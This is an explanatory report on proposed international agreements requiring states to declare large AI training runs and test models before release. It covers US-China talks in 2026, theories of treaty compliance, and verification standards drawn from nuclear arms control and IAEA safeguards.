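# International AI agreements on reporting and testing training runs: standards of compliance and conditions for joining

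## What an agreement on training runs would require, and what exists now

In an international agreement on AI training runs, states would promise one another to report the largest computations that produce AI models and to test the resulting models for dangerous capabilities before release. The idea comes from arms control, where rival states declare what they hold and then look for ways to check each other's declarations. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, opened official talks on AI in 2026. By early December they had agreed to keep talking and to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither had publicly promised the other to report a training run or test a model.

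### The basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. The computer passes examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually add later stages to teach the model to follow instructions or work through hard problems. Whether those stages count as part of the run depends on the rule.

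A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a run. A developer can calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The outsider doesn't need to know anything about the model, which is much of the reason proposals for international rules start from computation.

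A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a duty applies. Laws and treaty drafts already use such thresholds, set at different levels. Training computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. A state concerned about a model's capabilities therefore has reason to ask for a safety test as well.

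A safety test examines a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Testers may set the model tasks from a dangerous field, or they may act as attackers and try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is known as red teaming. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, lists three dangers that American and Chinese experts could discuss first: help with cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could badly damage critical infrastructure.

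### From a state's promise to a developer's conduct

Companies train most AI models, in data centres that they own or rent, so an agreement between governments can bind them only through national law. *Proving the Negative*, a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and foreign policy, describes how this could work between two governments. Each state's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power) and operators of large computing clusters to generate records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would ask for access to the site on terms that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as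 a significant breach and what consequences follow.

Compliance can fail at several points. A state may sign the agreement but pass no law to implement it, or pass a law that its regulator cannot enforce. A developer may misread the rule, or hide a training run from both its own government and the other state. The other state may see only an undeclared run, and must then judge which of these happened.

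A government's control over its developers depends on the laws it already has. In a case described by MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic, an American developer, released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control order that restricted foreign access to Fable and to Mythos, a more capable model, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. The case shows that a government can act on a developer within days when it already has a suitable legal power. But the order dealt with foreign access, and a duty to declare training runs to a rival state would probably need its own legal basis.

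### The reference case

In a simple reference case, two rival states each promise to declare every training run above a set amount of computation before it starts, and to test the model before release. This adapts a case from War on the Rocks that concerns the United States and China and contains only the first promise. That version bans any run above the threshold, on a defined class of chips, unless the developer's state has declared it and monitors can follow it.

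Suppose a company in one of the two states plans such a run. It files a declaration with its own government, which passes the agreed facts to the secretariat. During the run, the data centre's operator keeps the records the law requires, and the secretariat compares them with the declared size. After the run, the company or an outside body must test the model before the company may release it. The rival state then has to assess both whether the run matched the declaration and how well the model was tested. The run uses electricity and chips and leaves traces, but power consumption and chip inventories cannot be used to judge the quality of the testing. Adding the testing duty therefore makes the agreement more useful but harder to check.

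The reference case requires warning but leaves both states free to keep building stronger models. War on the Rocks presents this as weaker than a cap on capabilities, but something rivals might accept because surprise would harm each of them less. The argument depends on what the two states believe about the race. Both have a reason to give warning if neither expects a small lead to last and a sudden scramble to catch up would do more harm than secrecy does good. But if a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the state in front has no such reason, and only the one behind would want the agreement. The article assumes that a bargain is possible and does not try to prove it. It also treats the two-state form as a simplification, since a working regime would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services.

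### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far taken a looser approach. Their first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the new round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two states had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration.

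President Trump and President Xi revived the idea at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed on gov.cn that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Observers disagreed about its purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the talks might produce a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted less than either, proposing that experts exchange methods of testing and reducing risk and that neither side make its conduct depend on the other's. They argue that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, since each state would have kept humans in control whatever the other did.

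That approach requires little trust and exposes few secrets, but it gives neither state any assurance about the other. A government that tests its models only because it thinks testing is wise can stop when it changes its mind, and it has no obligation to tell its rival.

In early September, Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the coming talks would be the first US-China talks in Trump's second term devoted wholly to AI. Expectations were low. In Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Without agreement on such terms, the two governments are some way from writing a threshold into a treaty. The talks had taken place by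 24 September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

A summit in Washington followed within days, and the White House then published its outcomes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists two. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting due by November. They would also open a channel for messages about incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Even a well-defined channel would differ from a reporting duty, because an incident notice follows something that has gone wrong, whereas a declaration under the reference case comes before the run begins.

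Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks on the American side, came closest to addressing testing. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A state could share its methods and still release a model without using them.

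That exchange was to take place in Shenzhen, where the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met on 18 and 19 November. The leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). On AI, the 23-point text only commends APEC's efforts to advance discussion, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). Stronger wording would not have been binding either, because the text describes APEC's work as voluntary, non-binding and based on consensus, according to AiF's *Участники АТЭС планируют превратить эту площадку в «фабрику идей»* (2026).

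Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen, which led to two announcements on 20 November. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

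VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, and the two governments describe it differently. Bessent spoke of military decisions, while Xi, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI in general under human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without a shared text, neither state could show that the other had violated the understanding.

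It is unclear how far the US government intends to go toward an agreement. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

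The next occasion is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, at Doral near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi are generally expected to meet there privately, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and adds that Trump did not say who would attend for China. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) cited sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Any progress on AI in Miami is therefore more likely to come from their private meeting, if it takes place, than from the G20 itself.

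### The leaders' call and the White House accord

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. According to Hindustan Times (2026), it calls for developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to do their work. It also calls for governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for members of the United Nations to explore a new institution. This institution could set standards, enable verification (states checking each other's conduct) and convene governments when a model crosses a defined level of capability.

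This comes closer to the reference case than anything Washington and Beijing have published. But the call is not binding and defines no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list of signatories. The United States and China are the two states in the reference case, and a testing rule that their developers could ignore would leave out many of the models that prompted the call.

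The closest thing to a testing duty in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. As National Law Review describes it, a company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee follows up on the findings. The signatories left open who qualifies as an independent auditor and what the auditor must test, and they did not commit to publishing the results.

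Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It covers only the developer's end of the chain from state to developer. The United States could not offer it to China as proof of anything, because a company could drop its audits without breaking any law. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and such a statute would provide part of the missing connection between state and developer.

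None of these arrangements requires a state to report a training run or test a model. The dialogue commits the two governments to meet, and the incident channel commits them to exchange messages of an undefined kind. The APEC text and the leaders' call commit nobody to anything, and the accord depends on six companies keeping their promises.

### Four questions for a state that considers joining

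A government that wanted to turn these beginnings into the reference case would have to decide how much compliance to require of its rival and how much proof of it to demand. Perfect proof is not available, and the choice is partly political, as it was in 1963, when the United States asked for seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. The government would also have to define the reporting and testing duties by deciding where the threshold lies, what a declaration contains, which tests count and who carries them out.

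A state that does more than the agreement asks may give away secrets or slow its own developers for nothing in return, while a state that does less may deprive its rival of the warning that the agreement was meant to provide. Rules that work for missiles in silos may not work for software. The same cluster of chips can serve a commercial product one week and a military programme the next, and once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, users can change it without the developer's knowledge.

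## What compliance means

Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires. In the reference case, a state complies if its declaration of a training run arrives before the run begins and contains the agreed facts, whatever the state's motives. Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that a state can comply with a rule even if the rule had no influence on its behaviour.

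How seriously people take breaches of a rule depends partly on their view of law. *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions* (Kingsbury, 1998) describes a view of law as a body of rules. On that view, a working legal system needs a reasonable degree of conformity, and widespread breaches call the existence of the law into question. Someone who sees a treaty as a framework within which governments keep bargaining will find the same breaches less alarming.

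### Compliance, implementation, effectiveness and verification

Implementation means putting an agreement into practice by passing a law, writing regulations, setting up a regulator and enforcing the rules. A state can comply without doing any of this. After the Soviet Union broke up, economic collapse cut industrial pollution so far that the successor states met many of their environmental commitments without acting on them. Raustiala expected this compliance to end once their economies recovered. Similarly, a state would comply by accident with a duty to report large training runs for as long as its companies couldn't get enough chips for one.

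Effectiveness is the extent to which an agreement reduces the danger that led states to make it. Because many things affect a complex problem at once, Raustiala uses the more modest test of whether the rule produced observable, desired changes in behaviour. The whaling treaties failed even this test, because for most of their history the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Whalers complied almost perfectly while barely changing what they did. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

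Rules can also change behavior when most people break them. American drivers routinely exceed speed limits, yet the limits probably slow traffic. Montana provided a rough test when it replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first months, according to figures Raustiala cites, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%, and most of the fast drivers came from other states. Los Angeles tried for decades to meet federal air standards and failed. The number of days a year on which it exceeded the ozone limit still fell, from about 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999, though the law was probably not the only cause.

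Compliance is separate from verification, because a state may comply without anyone being able to confirm it. In 2022 Russia halted inspections under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and in 2023 it suspended its participation. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but the loss of inspections made that hard to confirm, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). A state can also falsify its records to look compliant, as the Soviet Union appears to have done for years with its whale catches. The Soviet Union also developed biological weapons under a convention that had no inspection system, and the programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it.

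In the reference case, a state implements the agreement when it passes a reporting law and staffs a regulator. It complies when its declarations arrive on time and its developers test their models. The secretariat's checks are the verification. The agreement is effective if fewer dangerous models reach the public, or if the rivals surprise each other less.

### What a state owes when a company trains the model

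Lawyers distinguish duties of result, which require a state to bring about an outcome, from duties of conduct, which require it to make an effort or take certain steps. The treaties on the ozone layer contain both. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate in research and exchange information as far as their means and capabilities allowed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, from 1986 levels by 2000.

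Due diligence is the usual standard for judging a duty of conduct. A state must make a serious effort, with the means it has, to stop people under its control from doing what is prohibited. It has to pass suitable rules, supervise the activity and act on warnings. If a company evades a well-run system, the state has not broken its duty. Under international law, a private company's act generally counts as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled it, but the state is responsible for its own failure to supervise.

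The distinction matters less when a treaty regulates something only governments do. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which any state, however poor, can comply with by not testing. But to keep a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, a government has to legislate, write detailed regulations and enforce them, because the emissions come from power stations and cars. Training runs resemble the sulphur dioxide case, since companies carry out most of them.

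Chayes and Chayes suggest that a state may count as compliant once it has taken the formal legal steps, and that other states can fairly blame it if it has not. But they add that a working regulator needs technical judgement, capable officials and money, and that even rich Western states have built regulatory systems without being confident that they would succeed. Inspectors who examined Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1990s found that it had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although those governments presumably had as much will and ability to control such exports as any other.

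The reference case could use either kind of duty. If each state promises that every run above the threshold will be declared, one hidden run puts the state in breach, even if the company deceived its own government. A rival that finds the run can then judge compliance fairly easily. If each state promises only due diligence, the rival must also examine budgets, staffing and past investigations, and a government that quietly tolerated the run has a ready excuse. But strict responsibility would put governments in breach even when they had done everything they could to prevent hidden runs.

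A treaty could make each state strictly responsible for runs in its own laboratories and require due diligence over private ones. It could also require a government that discovers an undeclared run to tell its rival promptly. This duty would make it somewhat easier to tell a deceived government from a complicit one, because only the complicit one would have reason to hide a run it knew about.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. The proposal does not cover private companies' agents, so it does not settle what obligations a government has for a company's training run.

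### Minor and material breaches

Under article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a material breach by one side lets the other suspend the treaty. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision that is essential to achieving the treaty's aims. A lesser breach leaves the treaty in force, but the state at fault is still responsible for it.

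The wording concerns the importance of the provision, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough. If the purpose of the reference case is to give warning, concealing a run above the threshold would violate its central provision, but a clerical error in a declaration normally would not. Failures to test are harder to classify. A state that lets a company release a model without any test has plainly defeated the purpose, but if a company skips one test out of twenty, that test may have been a formality or the only one that mattered. Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach, so the two governments could decide in advance how to treat such cases, as War on the Rocks recommended.

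A state may also prefer not to use its right to suspend. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. According to Chayes and Chayes, many observers regarded this as a deliberate and flagrant violation, and American officials argued over whether to call it a material breach. The United States never seriously pursued withdrawal. It pressed the Soviet Union about the radar for years and linked the issue to progress on later agreements, until the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

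### The dispute over how much compliance is enough

Chayes and Chayes argue that nobody can show statistically whether states usually keep their treaties or break them whenever it suits them. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They therefore assume that states tend to keep their word, because they think this assumption is the most useful for improving compliance. In their account, governments save effort by following a settled rule instead of repeatedly working out whether to follow it. Governments also help write the treaties they sign and need not sign one that goes against their interests, and many officials feel bound by law.

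If states tend to comply, most apparent breaches must have causes other than deliberate cheating. Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully met its requirement to report annual CFC consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the data without technical help.

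Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs an "acceptable" level of compliance, judged by the interests it protects. American police, for example, tolerate average speeds of perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union every year of violating arms control treaties, but stayed in them because the alleged violations did not threaten the basic bargain. In their view, governments should mostly settle disputes about what a treaty means, help states that lack the capacity to comply, and make states' conduct visible, and should reserve coercion for flagrant violations.

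Chayes and Chayes argue that the acceptable level of compliance is a political choice. Economists would increase enforcement until its marginal cost equaled the value of the added compliance, but Chayes and Chayes object that nobody can measure either quantity. They expect a state to tolerate less noncompliance when it relies heavily on another state's performance. They also think a treaty may collapse once defections reach a critical level, or after a flagrant violation by a major member. An agreement between two rivals has little protection against this, because one defector is half the membership.

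Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what follows from it. States choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. They compare this to a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. She finds no more in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, than in a rival district that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier music.

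For treaties, the counterpart of musical difficulty is what they call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They then assume that the temptation to cheat grows with depth. This assumption applies where each state would gain by cheating while the other complies, although both do better if both comply than if both cheat. In their model of a trade agreement, two states would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. The threat of withdrawing cooperation for two periods can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

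If both premises hold, a world of shallow treaties would have high compliance and little enforcement, even if deep treaties could not survive without enforcement. A government could then learn very little from the good record about compliance with an agreement that required real sacrifices.

Downs and colleagues support this by looking at what well-kept treaties required. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement of 1979, required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Economists who studied the Montreal Protocol concluded that it largely formalized cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. By contrast, countries repeatedly violated the ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, exceeding the limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly.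 Ship designers know how much their ships weigh, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains these violations well.

These cases do not establish a general law. Downs and colleagues present the breaches as counterexamples, not as typical cases, and they acknowledge that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War without enforcement provisions. They reply that the cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. This is plausible, but it shows that their measure depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the agreement. They also concede that new ideas, technology and changes in prices have contributed more to regulatory cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

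Both sides cite the history of oil pollution by tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but captains widely ignored them. In 1978 governments began to require new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because authorities could credibly threaten a penalty when they could easily see whether the equipment was there.

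Later research on the International Monetary Fund supports the point about selection. IMF members can choose when to accept a stricter set of rules on currency, and Raustiala, citing work by Beth Simmons, reports that governments often wait until they are ready and able to comply. Their good record afterwards therefore does not show that the rules made them comply, although wanting to qualify and reassure investors may have given them a goal.

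Which account fits the reference case depends on how much a state could gain from a hidden training run. The remedies that Chayes and Chayes favour would do much to improve compliance if the gain is small. If it is large, the fact that states have complied with easy treaties gives little reason to expect them to comply with this one.

### Why the compliance rate can mislead

Suppose that developers plan 100 risky runs a year. Agreement A forbids 5 of them and stops all 5, while Agreement B forbids 60 and stops 45. A's compliance rate is 100% and B's is only 75%, but B stops nine times as many runs, leaving 55 risky runs to go ahead compared with 95 under A.

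The comparison still requires an estimate of how many runs developers would have dropped without either agreement. If they would have dropped 4 of A's 5 runs and 15 of B's 45 anyway, A prevented one run and B prevented 30.

B is not necessarily the better choice for a state, however. Its 15 violations may include the most dangerous runs, and if all 15 take place in one country, the other has given up runs while its rival moved ahead. A government would want to know who broke the rule and what they gained. A reporting rule can also produce more information despite a lower compliance rate. A threshold that covers 60 runs brings 45 declarations at 75% compliance, while a higher threshold that covers 5 runs brings at most 5, so the lower threshold leaves the rival much better informed.

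### Three hard cases

Suppose a company starts a 90-day training run and its declaration arrives ten days late. The company has broken national law. The state is also in breach under a duty of result, but under due diligence its compliance depends on whether it set a clear deadline, pursued the company and penalised it. The rival still has 80 days' notice, so the warning keeps most of its value, though it would have none if the declaration came after the model's release. Chayes and Chayes observe that states generally have a disappointing record of filing treaty reports, and that others often excuse the lapse as technical where reporting is not central to the bargain. In the reference case, the declaration is one of the two things each state promised, so repeated lateness would be hard to excuse as technical.

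A state might pass the required law but fund no inspectors. Taking these formal steps might be enough on Chayes and Chayes's account, but the state would probably fail a due diligence test unless it really lacked the means to do more. The United States and China could hardly claim that, but a small state that hosts a single large data centre might, and it could need help with staff and training. The state's companies may still declare every run, as the reporting duty requires, but they would be doing so out of goodwill, and the rival would have less evidence that the declarations were complete. A treaty that required each state to employ inspectors and report how many sites they visited would make such a failure easier to see.

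The last case is a run just below the threshold, such as one of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the threshold is 10²⁶. The company does not have to declare the run, and the state complies. Chayes and Chayes cite Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court, who held that people may deliberately go as close to a legal line as they like, provided they do not cross it. If the company shrank a larger project to fit, the agreement has changed its behaviour, but the rival gets no warning of a model trained with only 1% less compute than the threshold. If later training stages add another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total reaches 1.01 × 10²⁶, and two governments could disagree in good faith about whether those stages count.

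Even an honest calculation may not reassure a rival. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had a special legal unit check its missile defence tests against the ABM Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and often relied on design limits that outsiders could not observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A government that used confidential records to vouch for a training run at 99% of the threshold would be asking for similar trust.

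Staying silent about such cases can also do harm. Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had placed other radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where their legality was debatable, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought that this encouraged the Soviet government to build the next one further inland. A state in the reference case therefore has reason to ask its rival about runs close to the threshold, without accusing it of a breach.

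## How much assurance a state should have before it joins

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so checking compliance required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

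The value of three or seven inspections depended on how many suspicious tremors there were to check. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 in a year and one of them was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 7% chance of finding it, and three would have a 3% chance. If better instruments cut the number of suspicious tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 70% and 30%. Washington also never got the seven inspections it wanted. If the two sides could have settled their other disputes, its choice was between three inspections and no limit on underground tests.

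### Four standards

No monitoring system can make a government certain that its rival complies. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from a 1985 book that Allan Krass wrote at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that evidence can prove a state has violated a treaty but can never prove that no hidden violation remains. Some American critics of arms control came close to demanding such proof. One senator objected when Defense Secretary Harold Brown called a treaty "adequately" verifiable, and suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious of a husband who said he was adequately faithful. Another critic proposed a "theorem" that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. This is true by definition, so it would count equally against every treaty.

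Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, defended a lower standard in a December 1987 speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He considered verification "effective" if a state could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. He was discussing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some of these missiles. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer any hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that much access to American territory. But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little military use, because the United States would notice if the Soviet Union tested them, trained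 troops to operate them or maintained bases for them.

That argument works best if the other side has declared its starting stock honestly. A February 1988 newspaper cutting in the same CIA file, citing unnamed sources, describes a disagreement in the Pentagon over whether the Soviet Union could keep a substantial covert force beyond the 650 SS-20 missiles it had declared. An agreement that relied on counting AI chips would have the same weakness if the first count were wrong.

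The older American standard was "adequate" verification. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond. This is almost the same as Nitze's definition, but officials applying the two standards treated small or ambiguous breaches differently. Brown told the Senate that cheating small enough to escape notice would not be worth the political risk to the Soviet Union, and that American intelligence would notice cheating large enough to matter. Officials who accepted this could overlook minor breaches. According to SIPRI, the Reagan administration also wanted to reduce ambiguity, through simpler treaties or more Soviet cooperation with monitoring.

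Reducing ambiguity also has drawbacks. SIPRI notes that a government that signed only unambiguously verifiable agreements would have to give up on banning chemical weapons. Monitors who look for every small breach also raise more false alarms. Suppose they watch 100 data centres, one of which hides an undeclared run. If they have a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, only about 15% of their alarms will be correct.

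Critics thought the adequate standard had failed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argues that Soviet violations were often militarily significant and that verification had not deterred them. Its main example is the SS-25, a missile it considers a breach of the SALT II treaty. Brown's argument also depended on the size of the existing arsenals, since a few extra missiles would change little when each side had thousands. But one hidden training run could matter a great deal if it produced a far more capable AI model, and Brown's reasoning would then hold only if such a run were hard to hide.

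The least demanding test is whether joining the treaty is better than having no agreement, even if the state would have preferred a different treaty. Soviet negotiators in the 1950s were impatient with demands for more assurance. Their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the test ban talks to arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. An American could have replied that a ban was not worth agreeing to if it would not last.

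The comparison has to include the harm from false confidence, which can make a weak agreement worse than none. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warns that a government that wrongly believes a threat has gone will probably neglect other ways of reducing it, and that a rival may cheat precisely because nobody can detect the cheating.

Whichever standard a government chooses, someone must decide whether the evidence meets it. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes a process in which data come from satellites, inspectors and other sources, analysts compare and interpret the data, and political leaders judge whether the remaining uncertainties matter and how to respond. A US president who submits a treaty to the Senate must include a formal assessment of its verification, according to the Foreign Service Journal, so the argument over standards begins before the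 country joins.

### How the IAEA puts numbers on a standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has had to turn a standard much like Nitze's into instructions for inspectors. It starts from the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for a state to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

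The agency then sets timeliness goals based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors traditionally aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. The goal is three months if the material is still in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

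Inspectors rarely check everything, so they also need a target for the probability of detection. If a state has secretly emptied 10 of the 100 containers in a store, an inspector who opens 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding an empty one. If the state has emptied only one container, the chance falls to 20%. What counts as a significant amount therefore has a large effect on the cost of inspection. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium is a convention, and critics have argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb from much less.

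For AI, the obvious counterpart of a significant quantity is a compute threshold. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would limit the scale of training and track chips to check compliance (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 289 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000.

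A state can set a timeliness goal by subtracting the time it needs to respond from the time its rival needs to gain an advantage. Suppose the response takes 60 days and the advantage comes as soon as the run ends. Monitors would then have 229 days to find a hidden run on 10,000 chips. A run on 100,000 chips would end a month before the response was ready, even if monitors noticed it on the first day. Later training stages and preparations for release might add some time. If they didn't add enough, monitors would have to notice something earlier, such as the delivery of the chips or the construction of the data centre. Nitze's argument about missiles similarly relied on the tests and bases that a violator would need before its weapons were useful.

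The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, while better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. If that computation halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years to cover models of the same capability. The two governments would have to keep lowering their significant quantity, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

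The testing duty has no natural unit at all, since one skipped test may matter far more than another.

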